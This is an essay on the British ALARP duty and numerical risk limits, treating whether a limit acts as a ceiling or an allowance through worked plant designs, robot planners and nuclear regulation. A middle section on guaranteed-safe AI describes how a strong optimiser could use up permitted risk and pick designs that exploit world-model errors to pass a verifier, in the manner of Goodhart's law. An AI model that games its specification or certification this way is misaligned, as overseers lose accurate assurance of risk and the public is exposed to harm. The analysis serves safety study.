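# ALARP and numerical safety targets: risk limits as ceilings rather than allowances

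## Why a permitted level of risk tends to be used up

"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is the British standard for how far those who create a danger must reduce it. It works alongside numerical safety targets, which set a level of risk that a power station or an aircraft must not exceed. A target alone determines only whether a design is too dangerous, not whether a firm should make a passing design safer still. Regulators in different industries have answered that question differently. It now arises in artificial intelligence too, where some researchers want to write a permitted probability of harm into a mathematical specification and have a computer check that an AI system meets it.

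Risk in this field combines how often a harmful event happens with how bad it is. A hazard that kills one person every ten years and a hazard that kills a hundred people every thousand years both average 0.1 deaths a year, though a regulator may well treat them differently. For people living or working near one site, a more useful measure is individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies from the hazard in a given year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the British nuclear industry, where a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of plant operation.

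The same numerical risk limit can work as a ceiling or as an allowance, depending on what the rules require of a designer who is already below it. Nobody may exceed a ceiling, and the designer must still reduce risk below it where that is reasonable, whereas an allowance may be used in full. Koessler and colleagues describe the usual procedure in industries that apply risk thresholds directly. A company compares its risk estimate with the threshold, adds safety measures if the estimate is too high, and repeats. Followed literally, this procedure stops as soon as the estimate falls below the threshold, which makes the threshold an allowance.

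### Four designs under one limit

Suppose a firm is building a plant that will expose 100 people to some danger for 50 years. The regulator limits individual risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, and the firm's engineers have drawn up four designs.

| Design | Individual risk per year | Added cost | Expected deaths over 50 years | Share of the limit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 in 100,000 | none | 0.45 | 90% |
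| B | 3 in 100,000 | £0.5m | 0.15 | 30% |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | £1.3m | 0.05 | 10% |
| D | 1 in 1,000,000 | £2.2m | 0.005 | 1% |

The number of expected deaths is the yearly risk to each person multiplied by 5,000 person-years (100 people for 50 years). Design A has 0.45 expected deaths, which means slightly more than one chance in three that the plant kills somebody during its life. For design D the chance is about one in 200.

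All four designs satisfy the limit, so if the limit is the only rule, the firm builds A, the cheapest. It has no reason to consider design B, which would avert 0.3 expected deaths for half a million pounds. If the limit were tightened to 5 in 100,000, the firm would build B, and at 2 in 100,000 it would build C, but each time it would stop at the cheapest design that passes.

Let c(r) be the lowest cost at which the firm can achieve individual risk r, and let L be the limit. The firm minimises c(r) subject to r ≤ L. If a slightly riskier design were cheaper and still within the limit, the firm would already have chosen it. So as long as accepting more risk lowers cost, the firm chooses a design at L, or the riskiest available design below it.

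Optimisation theory expresses the same point with a multiplier λ, which measures how much the firm would save if the regulator relaxed the limit L by a small amount. The complementary slackness condition says that λ × (L − r) = 0 at the firm's best choice, so either the risk r is exactly at the limit or λ is zero. When λ is zero, a further cut in risk has no value in the calculation, because expected deaths cost the firm nothing while the risk is below L.

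This argument assumes a designer who gains by cutting safety and is bound only by the limit, and real designers rarely fit that exactly. They have to consider lawsuits, insurers and their professional reputations, and engineers often leave a margin because their own estimates may be off. In Britain they also have a duty to reduce risk further unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. If none of these applies, the firm has no reason to spend more than design A costs.

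### What planning software does with a risk budget

Planning algorithms offer a fairly clean test of the argument because they pursue only the objective and constraints that programmers give them. Robotics researchers often use a chance constraint, which limits the probability of some bad event to a given number. They commonly call that number a risk budget, a term that suggests an allowance.

*Chance-Constrained Active Inference* (2021) describes a method that starts from the probabilities a planner would arrive at with no constraint. If the chance of ending up outside the safe region is already within the permitted ε, nothing changes. If it is higher, the method rescales the probabilities so that this chance is exactly ε, which pushes the probability "(just) back inside the safe region".

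Cruder methods leave some of the permitted risk unused. In *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), a controller has to keep a randomly disturbed system within its boundaries with a total failure probability of at most 3%. Splitting the 3% evenly across the moments when a violation could happen leaves most of it unused, since the system may be nowhere near a boundary for much of the time. An iterative method instead moves the permitted risk to where it is useful, which brings the true failure probability very close to 3%. Researchers call unused risk "conservatism" and count it as a defect. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) includes an estimate that, with a 1% limit, its own approximation gives a true failure probability of about 0.99%. The cruder method gave people near the machine some extra safety, which better optimisation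 removed.

*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026) tests a robot planner in a simulated warehouse, where the short route crosses a zone in which people pick stock and the long route goes around it. With no risk limit, 30.7% of trips ended in contact with a moving obstacle. Under a budget of 30% the contact rate was 26.8%, and under a budget of 2% it was 1.1%. The average cost of a trip rose from 22.41 to 33.99 over that range. The robot did not use its whole budget, but its contact rate fell as the budget was tightened.

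Risk can stay below a limit under two conditions. One is that the available options have large gaps in risk between them. No single route in the warehouse had a contact rate near 15%, so at intermediate risk budgets a planner confined to one fixed route had to take a much longer and much safer one. This protection is lost if the planner can mix routes. Arief and colleagues' planner switched between two routes from trip to trip, which gave it an average contact rate between theirs and cut the cost at those budgets from 29.35 to 25.49.

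A firm with many plants could do the same with the four designs. Under a limit of 2 in 100,000, a single plant must use design C, at £1.3m. If the limit applies to the average across plants, the firm can build half of them to design B and half to design C, meet the limit exactly, and pay an average of £0.9m per plant. People beside the B plants would face a risk of 3 in 100,000. This complies only if the regulator set the limit for the average rather than for each person.

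The other condition is that greater safety requires no sacrifice in performance. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Carer and Abdin, 2026) describes a planner trained to choose the positions from which a small spacecraft photographs a satellite. Navigation and thruster errors can take the craft inside a 30-metre keep-out sphere, and Carer and Abdin capped the rate of such violations at five levels between 1% and 20%. The actual rates ranged from about 0.5% under the strictest caps to 13.3% under the loosest. As the cap tightened from 20% to 1%, fuel use fell from 15.4 to 10.6 metres per second, and the share of the satellite photographed barely changed.

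So, as the theory predicts, the planner did not use up the permitted risk. The result under the loose 20% cap fits the theory less well, though. The planner settled on a policy with 13.3% violations and a longer tour that used more fuel, although a policy that was both safer and more efficient existed. The loose cap probably put too little pressure on the training process to find it. The study covers one satellite, on which about ten viewpoints are enough to see nearly everything, so the pattern may not carry over to harder inspections. Still, it is a reason to doubt that an optimiser will find safety gains that require no trade-off unless its objective pushes it to look for them.

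### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers have proposed the same kind of limit for advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that testing alone cannot give enough assurance about the most dangerous systems, because testers can always miss a failure. It proposes that developers give such systems a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components.

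- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know which distribution is right.
- The safety specification gives a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) with a world model. The number could be the probability of a stated harm.
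- The verifier computes or bounds that number and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit.

Dalrymple and colleagues count a system as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies in "some permissible set", but they do not specify the set. For a probability of harm, the natural choice is every value from zero up to a limit L. In one of their examples, which takes roughly this form, an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA would verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound.

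For the plant, the world model would describe the machinery and the people around it, and the specification would require an individual risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year. The verifier would pass all four designs. An AI system told to keep costs down would then propose design A, with a correct certificate.

Dalrymple and colleagues say in a footnote that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". If a goal has no upper end, a powerful system always has something to gain by optimising further, possibly in ways its makers never foresaw. A goal that can be fully met avoids this. But once the system has met the bound, all its remaining effort goes into the task, and with a fixed limit on risk that means using up whatever risk the limit still allows. The section on writing the duty as a formal specification discusses whether a specification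 can require more without bringing back the endless pressure to optimise.

A strong optimiser is likely to use more of the permitted risk than human designers do. A design team compares only a handful of options. Design A leaves a tenth of the limit unused only because nobody drew a plant at 9.9 in 100,000, and software that can generate and cost a million variants will probably find one. People also consider things that nobody wrote down. An engineer may feel uneasy about 0.45 expected deaths and argue for design B, but an AI system trained to cut costs within the limit will argue for B only if its training happened to instil a similar concern.

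Errors in the world model make this worse. A fifth design might save another £0.3m by leaving out a relief valve, while the world model omits the accident that the valve prevents. The verifier would then certify a risk of 9.5 in 100,000 when the true figure is 50 in 100,000, or 2.5 expected deaths. A human team could make the same mistake, but an optimiser searching for cheap designs just under the limit will tend to select designs that exploit such mistakes, because removing the valve cuts the cost without raising the calculated risk.

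Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the system it governs is good at optimising. Yu (2026) likewise warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that good predictions do not establish a world model's safety, since errors at any stage can lead to unsafe decisions.

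Their remedies are to overestimate danger wherever the model is unsure, to include the chance that the model is wrong, and to monitor the running system and hand control to a simpler backup if the model's predictions fail. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, confidence in a plan that it certifies as safe over n steps should be (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 1,000 and 1,000 steps, that confidence is about 37%, which leaves up to a 63% chance of model error, far above a risk limit of 1 in 10,000.

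Overestimating risk leaves some margin below the limit. If the world model is right, a verifier that returns a guaranteed upper bound can only overestimate the risk, so a plant certified at 1 in 10,000 may have an actual risk of a third of that. But this margin is accidental, like the one left by splitting risk evenly in the control problem, and it will shrink as verification tools improve.

### The framework since 2024

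Dalrymple tried to put these ideas into practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

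Late in 2025 ARIA stopped the part of its Safeguarded AI programme that would have paid a dedicated team to develop specialised AI models. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he now expected many of the same abilities to arrive without ARIA's money. He also argued that proof checkers give AI systems feedback that is much harder to game than software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Proof checking guards against false proofs of safety, but it does nothing to reduce a risk correctly proved to be 9 in 100,000.

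Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that £18m has moved from training models to building verification tools, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become "less likely". ARIA also dropped a planned second round of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme runs to the end of 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists several of its theory grants as closed and others as active, including one on certifying AI agents under Alessandro Abate, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper. Outside the agency, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn their world models from experience in a form that a verifier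 can analyse.

Ammann's example of a specification is still an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, now measured against what would have happened had the system done nothing. Somebody also has to choose that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues say that it should ideally come from collective deliberation, and Ammann's thesis includes research on how the people affected might settle on acceptable levels of risk. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, the first of which was "Define the harms and acceptable risks".

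## The British duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable

Under British safety law, a firm whose design meets the risk limit must still adopt any further safety measure unless it can show that the cost is far out of proportion to the risk removed. This test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision.

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large amount of rock fell from the side and killed him. The side was hard fireclay, with no timber or lining to support it. The fall came from a "glassy slant", in this case a fossilised tree whose slippery surface did not bind to the rock around it. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner's only defence against a claim for damages was that securing them had not been reasonably practicable.

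The National Coal Board, which ran the mine, argued that the walls had been strong and firm, with no sign of a hidden defect. It added that if this roadway needed support, so did every roadway in every mine, and supporting them all would be unreasonably expensive. The court did not accept that the choice was between supporting all the roadways and supporting none. Only some needed support, and the Board had not tried to find out which, so it could not show that supporting those would have cost too much.

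Lord Justice Asquith described the calculation the Board should have made. The owner weighs the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave the risk alone only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The law therefore requires a good deal more than the measures whose benefits outweigh the sacrifice, but not everything physically possible.

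Asquith added that the owner has to make this calculation before the accident. The owner also bears the burden of proof, so an owner with no estimate of either the risk or the cost will struggle to defend itself. In the plant example, the firm could not defend design A by saying that it never looked at design B.

Parliament put the same idea into the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the main British statute on workplace safety, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act with local authorities, treats that phrase and ALARP as interchangeable outside formal legal drafting. HSE's staff guide, *ALARP "at a glance"*, describes the approach as setting goals for dutyholders (the people or firms legally responsible for a risk) and letting them choose the method. The guide keeps Asquith's burden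 of proof, so inspectors presume that a dutyholder will adopt a safety measure unless the dutyholder shows why not.

### How inspectors reach a decision

Most ALARP decisions involve no calculation. An inspector compares the controls on site with relevant good practice, meaning the standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when a dutyholder applies them properly to the cases they cover. HSE settles these standards in discussion with employers, trade associations, unions, suppliers and other government departments. A dutyholder may use other measures but must show that they control the risk at least as well.

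Relying on good practice avoids much argument about cost. If good practice for plants of this kind included the equipment that distinguishes design A from design B, the firm would have to fit it. The people who agreed the standard would already have considered whether the equipment was reasonably practicable, so the firm could not reopen the question with its own cost estimate.

Good practice can also lag behind what the best firms do. HSE tells inspectors not to enforce a stricter standard merely because a few employers have adopted it, since those employers may have had other reasons, such as an agreement with their staff. Inspectors can enforce the stricter standard only once HSE has evaluated it and accepted it as good practice. Until then, a firm that meets the ordinary standard will usually satisfy its inspector, so that standard works much like an allowance.

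Where the situation is complex, or the technology is too new to have established standards, the dutyholder follows whatever good practice exists and then looks for further ways to reduce the risk. The presumption is that the dutyholder will adopt any measure this search finds, and rejecting one requires comparing the risk with the sacrifice. Common sense is often enough for this, because many measures are obviously cheap and effective or obviously expensive and pointless. Otherwise, typically in high-hazard industries, the dutyholder carries out a cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on the risk removed and compares it with the cost.

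Under ALARP, a dutyholder must adopt a safety measure unless its costs are grossly disproportionate to its benefits. A measure can therefore be compulsory even when its costs exceed the monetary value of its benefits, whereas the usual rule in cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Where the initial risk is larger, HSE allows a greater disproportion before a measure can be rejected. It also considers matters outside the cost-benefit analysis, such as public concern about the hazard.

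HSE illustrates the test with two extreme cases. Spending £1m to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending £1m to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people would obviously be proportionate. The second judgement depends on the probability of the explosion, which HSE does not give. Suppose each death counts as £2m, so that the explosion would do £300m of harm, and a measure may cost up to five times its benefit. Then spending £1m to eliminate the explosion is required only if its chance of happening during the plant's life is at least 1 in 1,500. If the chance were one in a million, the expected benefit would be £300, and the £1m cost would be about 3,300 times that. In real cases, most of the difficulty lies in estimating the probability.

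### The test applied to the four designs

The calculation needs two numbers besides the cost and the risk. One is the value of preventing a fatality, V, the sum that analysts use for one statistical death avoided. The other is the disproportion factor, F, the number by which cost must exceed benefit before the firm may refuse a measure. The firm must take a step if

Δc ≤ F × V × ΔN

where Δc is the extra cost of the step and ΔN is the number of expected deaths it averts. HSE's guide sets no value for F and warns that there is "no simple formula for computing what is ALARP". For the four designs, let V be £2m and F be 5. Both figures are illustrative.

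| Step | Extra cost | Expected deaths averted | Money value of deaths averted | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | £0.5m | 0.3 | £0.6m | 0.83 |
| B to C | £0.8m | 0.1 | £0.2m | 4 |
| C to D | £0.9m | 0.045 | £0.09m | 10 |

Under plain cost-benefit analysis, which is the same test with F equal to 1, the firm moves from design A to B and stops there. With F at 5, it also has to move to C, even though that step costs four times the value of the deaths it averts. It may refuse the step to D, which costs ten times that value. The risk from design C is 10% of the regulator's limit, compared with 90% for design A.

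In the earlier calculation, an expected death cost the firm nothing once the risk was below the limit. It now costs F × V, or £10m. Adding that charge to the cost of each design gives £4.5m for A, £2.0m for B, £1.8m for C and £2.25m for D, so C is the cheapest. The limit does not affect this result, and the firm would still choose C if the regulator relaxed the limit tenfold or halved it.

The answer depends on the assumptions. Any factor from 4 up to just below 10 leads to C, but a factor of 3 leads to B. If the analyst discounts future deaths at 1.5% a year, as economists often discount future benefits, the deaths averted by the step from B to C are worth about £140,000 instead of £200,000. The ratio then rises to 5.7 and the firm may stop at B, which triples the expected deaths at the plant from 0.05 to 0.15.

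Taking the steps one at a time also matters. Moving directly from design A to design D costs £2.2m and averts 0.445 expected deaths, worth £0.89m, a cost-to-benefit ratio of about 2.5. On that comparison the firm would have to build D, although most of the benefit comes from the cheap early steps and the last £0.9m adds very little to it.

Lumping measures together can work in the firm's favour too. The equipment that turns A into B costs £0.5m and averts deaths worth £0.6m, so the firm could not justify refusing it on its own. If the firm presents it as part of a £3.5m package that otherwise does almost nothing for safety, the ratio of cost to benefit rises to 5.8, and the firm can reject the whole package unless an inspector notices that the cheap part would work without the rest. The search for options therefore matters at least as much as the arithmetic, and the dutyholder, who has the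 most to save, usually does it.

### Removing a safeguard and upgrading an old plant

The test has to keep the same bias towards safety when a firm wants to remove a safeguard as when it decides whether to install one. If the firm could recover the full cost of the equipment that separates C from B, removing it would save £0.8m and add 0.1 expected deaths, valued at £0.2m. The saving is four times the value of the added harm, but the firm was obliged to install the equipment on these same figures. If a regulator accepted plain cost-benefit analysis as a reason for removal, the firm could build C, pass its inspection and go back to B the following year.

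The firm usually could not recover the full cost by removing the equipment. Most of the £0.8m went on construction, so removal would save only the upkeep, say £100,000 over the rest of the plant's life. That is half the £200,000 value of the deaths the equipment averts, so even plain cost-benefit analysis favours keeping it. The firm never had to build design D, but if it did so voluntarily and the extra equipment also costs £100,000 to maintain, the ratio of cost to benefit is only about 1.1. On a strict reading, the firm would then have to keep a safeguard that it had been free not to install.

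HSE allows a dutyholder to drop from a standard it imposed on itself to one that HSE accepts as ALARP, for example by just meeting an approved code of practice. This is sensible because firms would hesitate to try better controls if they could never remove them. But it means the duty holds risk down only as far as the recognised standard, and the firm may withdraw any protection beyond it. HSE also accepts weaker controls where sound evidence shows that a hazard is significantly smaller than previously thought, provided that the new arrangements still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Neither case covers a firm whose only argument for removing a control is that it would save money.

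The duty can also become stricter. Dutyholders are supposed to review new methods of risk control from time to time. If a cheaper method cut the cost of the step from C to D from £0.9m to £0.4m, the ratio would fall from 10 to about 4.4, and new plants would have to be built to design D. Rebuilding an existing design C plant might cost £1.5m for the same benefit, and its operator could refuse. HSE accepts that it may not be reasonably practicable to bring older plant up to modern standards, though a partial upgrade may still be compulsory. HSE therefore calls it a fallacy that ALARP obliges firms to raise their standards continually. A firm that has taken every step up to the point of gross disproportion need do no more until the costs, the technology or the knowledge of the hazard changes.

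### Proof and paperwork

Because the dutyholder bears the burden of proof, firms have a strong incentive to produce plenty of analysis. The National Coal Board lost its case because it had done too little. A firm that wants to avoid an argument with its regulator may find it easier to add another report to the file than to add a valve to the plant, but the extra report does not reduce the risk.

This complaint is loudest in nuclear power. An operator's safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a facility is safe enough for its intended use. According to the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), these documents have become excessively detailed and serve as "regulatory compliance tools". The government wants operators to write short, practical statements that their own staff understand, instead of cases that consultants produce to "tick boxes for regulators".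 The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2026) similarly writes, in a consultation on its assessment principles, that a safety case is primarily for the operator and should help the people running a facility understand how it stays safe.

Some evidence suggests that uncertainty also leads firms to spend too much on safety. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* (BAT, or "best available techniques", is the equivalent environmental duty) reports feedback from the nuclear industry that it can be hard to work out what these duties require and to produce evidence of meeting them. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent panel that the government appointed in 2025 under the economist John Fingleton, concluded in its interim findings that current interpretations of "reasonably practicable" encourage risk aversion and a reluctance to challenge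 decisions.

This evidence comes mostly from the industry that bears the cost, and from a panel whose job was to find ways of building faster. A firm that says it cannot tell when to stop may be right that the law is vague, or it may dislike where the law tells it to stop. Still, the two problems can easily occur together. A firm can spend heavily on showing that small risks are even smaller while nobody notices an analyst's mistake about a large risk in the same file.

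### Should the disproportion be gross?

Judges introduced the word "gross", which does not appear in the 1974 Act. The Supreme Court cast doubt on it in 2011 in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*.

Mrs Baker worked in a knitting factory from 1971 to 1989, where noise of 85 to 90 decibels damaged her hearing. A 1972 Department of Employment code of practice recommended a limit of 90 decibels. The Factories Act 1961 required every workplace to be safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the Court of Appeal held that employers had been liable under it from 1978. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two. Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment, held that the Act imposed no stricter duty than the ordinary law of negligence, and that courts should judge both safety and practicability by the general knowledge and standards of the time.

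Lord Mance also called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which in his view requires the employer "simply to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable". *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes the passage in support of changing the test. The decision appears to have rested mainly on the standards of the time, so it does not show how much less he would have required of employers. HSE's guide still uses gross disproportion.

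The outcome of *Baker* may matter more than the remark for whether a limit is a ceiling or an allowance. The majority held that employers who kept factory noise below 90 decibels, the recognised limit, had done enough until the late 1980s, when a draft European directive and then a consultation document pointed to a lower figure. Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke, dissenting, thought that by 1976 employers should have realised from the code and other published material that noise below 90 decibels could damage hearing. In effect, the majority let employers treat the code's figure as an allowance rather than requiring them to look for harm below it, as the dissenters would have done. The duty to go lower depends on someone having reason to suspect that the recognised level is not safe.

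The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce took up Lord Mance's criticism in its final report, the Nuclear Regulatory Review, in November 2025. Nail reports that it recommended changing the law to replace the gross disproportion test with a test of what is "proportionate", taking account of several aspects of the level of risk. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed a substantively identical test in its submission to the Taskforce, so the two proposals are not independent. Nail notes that the change would matter well beyond the nuclear industry.

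The best argument for dropping "gross" is that money spent on one risk is not available for another. The step from B to C costs £8m for each death averted, while the step from A to B costs about £1.7m. If the firm or the country had other plants still at design A, spending the £0.8m on moving those plants to B, instead of one plant from B to C, could avert almost five times as many deaths. A society that made every firm stop at the same cost per death averted would save more lives for the same money.

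However, the firm that saves £0.8m by staying at B has no duty to spend the money on safety. The cheaper steps elsewhere are already compulsory because they pass either test, so they require enforcement rather than money from this plant.

Gross disproportion also protects against moderate errors, which matters when the firm doing the calculation gains from overstating costs. If the firm overstated the cost of the step from A to B by 25%, the ratio would rise from 0.83 to 1.04, and plain cost-benefit analysis would no longer require the step. With a factor of 5, the firm would have to overstate the cost more than sixfold to avoid the step. It could also avoid the step by understating the risk by the same factor, and estimates of rare accidents can easily be that far out.

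Replacing "grossly disproportionate" with "proportionate" need not mean a disproportion factor of exactly 1. HSE already varies the acceptable disproportion with the size of the risk, so a multi-faceted test might change little for large hazards. But it would change the default, because a firm that must now prove a cost is excessive by a wide margin might need to show only that it exceeds what seems proportionate. At the example plant, that could mean building B instead of C.

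### What the government has promised

In March 2026 the UK government committed to defining the test in secondary legislation under the 1974 Act, to make the law easier for nuclear employers to apply. It said it would consult industry and trade unions over the summer and finalise any changes before the end of the year. It also promised that no option it takes forward will reduce the protection of workers or the public.

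These aims are hard to combine if the new definition lowers the factor. In the example, a move from 5 to 1 would save the firm £0.8m but add 0.1 expected deaths, which is a reduction in protection. A definition that only wrote down the current factor would be compatible with the promise, but it would not deliver what the Review asked for. The government may believe that firms currently do much more than the law requires, so that clarity alone would cut costs. That is plausible for some of the nuclear examples, but it supports clearer guidance rather than a weaker test.

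The courts excuse a firm from taking a safety measure only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The government's own summary of the law mistakenly reverses the two, so that a firm must act unless the benefit is "grossly disproportionate" to the cost. Read literally, this would excuse firms from the measures whose benefits far outweigh their costs.

The reforms have run late. The government had asked an expert panel to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector by June 2026, but on 27 July ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings before updating its own risk framework. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the Review's 47 recommendations. By the end of September, some clarifications were more than 90 days overdue, including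 one on risk definitions, which is probably the one expected from the panel. It is unclear whether the summer consultation on gross disproportion opened on time. The government expects to complete the whole programme by the end of 2027 (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026), but the Prime Minister and Chancellor who launched it have since left office. Until new regulations change it, dutyholders still have to meet the existing test.

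Guidance has changed faster. On 30 September ONR published a policy on how its inspectors use relevant good practice. In the announcement, which appears alongside Wangmo's article, ONR stresses that good practice is a regulatory concept and is not prescribed by law. Inspectors may draw on approved codes, published guidance and international sources, including those from other industries. This makes it easier for a dutyholder to argue for an unusual but equally safe design. It also makes it slightly less certain that meeting a recognised standard will be enough.

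HSE is reviewing the ALARP guidelines for inspectors that it published in 2001 and last amended in 2003. It has moved the old versions to the National Archives and is turning its wider framework for deciding which risks are tolerable into web pages. HSE has said it does not intend to change the principles in that framework.

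## Risk bands and numerical targets in British nuclear regulation

The duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable contains no numbers, but nuclear inspectors still have to decide which risks in a safety case deserve attention and when a plant is safe enough to leave alone. ONR's inspectors use two numerical marks for each kind of risk. A plant should not exceed the higher mark, and inspectors stop asking for improvements at the much lower one. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce concluded in 2025 that the lower mark had become a target everybody felt bound to hit. ONR now proposes to raise it for several kinds of radiation dose.

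### Three bands of risk

The numerical risk levels go back to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. In 1987 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public from nuclear power. HSE published its Tolerability of Risk framework in 1988 and revised it in 1992. In 2001 it extended the framework to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) describes that document as the main guide to how HSE and ONR interpret safety law.

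The framework has three bands. A risk in the top band is unacceptable even if nobody can reasonably reduce it. In the middle band, people tolerate a risk for the benefits that come with it, provided that the dutyholder has reduced it ALARP. In the bottom band, which HSE calls broadly acceptable, the ALARP duty still applies but regulators do not press for further reductions. The boundaries are expressed as an individual's annual risk of death, and the consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) repeats HSE's 2001 figures.

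| Boundary | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable / tolerable | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable / broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The bands are regulators' policy, but ALARP is a legal requirement, so a court could in principle find that a firm in the bottom band had broken the law by ignoring a cheap and obvious precaution.

### Basic Safety Levels and Basic Safety Objectives

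ONR applies the bands through its Safety Assessment Principles, the guidance inspectors use to judge safety cases. The 2014 edition has nine numerical targets. Three cover radiation doses in normal operation, one covers the faults that a plant's safety systems must be able to handle, and five cover the remaining risk from accidents. Each target has a Basic Safety Level and a Basic Safety Objective, which correspond to the upper and lower boundaries of the tolerable band. The table gives some of these values, with doses in millisieverts (mSv). An average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures.

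| What the target measures | Level | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose to staff who work with radiation | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
| Yearly dose to anyone off the site | 1 mSv | 0.02 mSv |
| Yearly risk of death from accidents, for any one person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Yearly frequency of accidents giving someone off the site 1 to 10 mSv | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Yearly frequency of accidents giving someone off the site over 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
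| Yearly risk of an accident that eventually kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

Only the two dose levels, 20 mSv and 1 mSv, are legal limits. ONR expects plants to meet the other levels, but an old plant that fails one may keep running if its operator shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as it can. Otherwise ONR considers shutting the plant down. Even for a plant just inside a level, ONR's policy is that the operator can refuse a safety measure only if it is very disproportionate, and that further improvements will very probably be reasonably practicable.

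The draft also discourages operators from using averaging to fill the limit, as the firm with many plants could in the earlier example. Repairs or dismantling work can raise the risk at a plant for a few weeks, but the increase may look small when spread over a whole year. ONR tells inspectors that a justification should not rest solely on such averaging or on the short duration of the work. It also tells them to be wary of an operator who keeps extending the period because the work is unfinished.

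### Where the 0.02 mSv comes from

Radiation protection relies on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every extra unit of dose adds the same chance of a fatal cancer, however small the dose. The usual figure is 5% per sievert, or 0.005% per millisievert. To find the yearly dose d that carries HSE's broadly acceptable risk of one in a million, ONR solves

0.05 × d = 0.000001

which gives d = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv. Someone who receives this dose every year adds a one-in-a-million chance, each year, of dying from cancer at some point in their life.

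The same calculation explains some of the other dose figures but not all of them. The 20 mSv limit for workers carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is HSE's upper boundary for workers. The 1 mSv limit for the public carries a risk of 1 in 20,000, half of the upper boundary for the public. But the objective for staff who work with radiation is also 1 mSv, and its risk is 50 times the broadly acceptable boundary of one in a million. Fingleton writes that the dose objectives in general combine HSE's risk bands with the no-threshold model, but of the three objectives for individual doses in normal operation, only the one for the public matches the broadly acceptable boundary.

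Critics of the 0.02 mSv objective point out that it is less than a hundredth of the average dose from all sources and a quarter of the dose from a single transatlantic flight. People in Cornwall, where the rocks release more radon, receive 8.3 mSv a year. In March 2026 the UK government agreed on these grounds that the figure was "overly conservative", and added that it leads regulators to impose upgrades with no health benefit.

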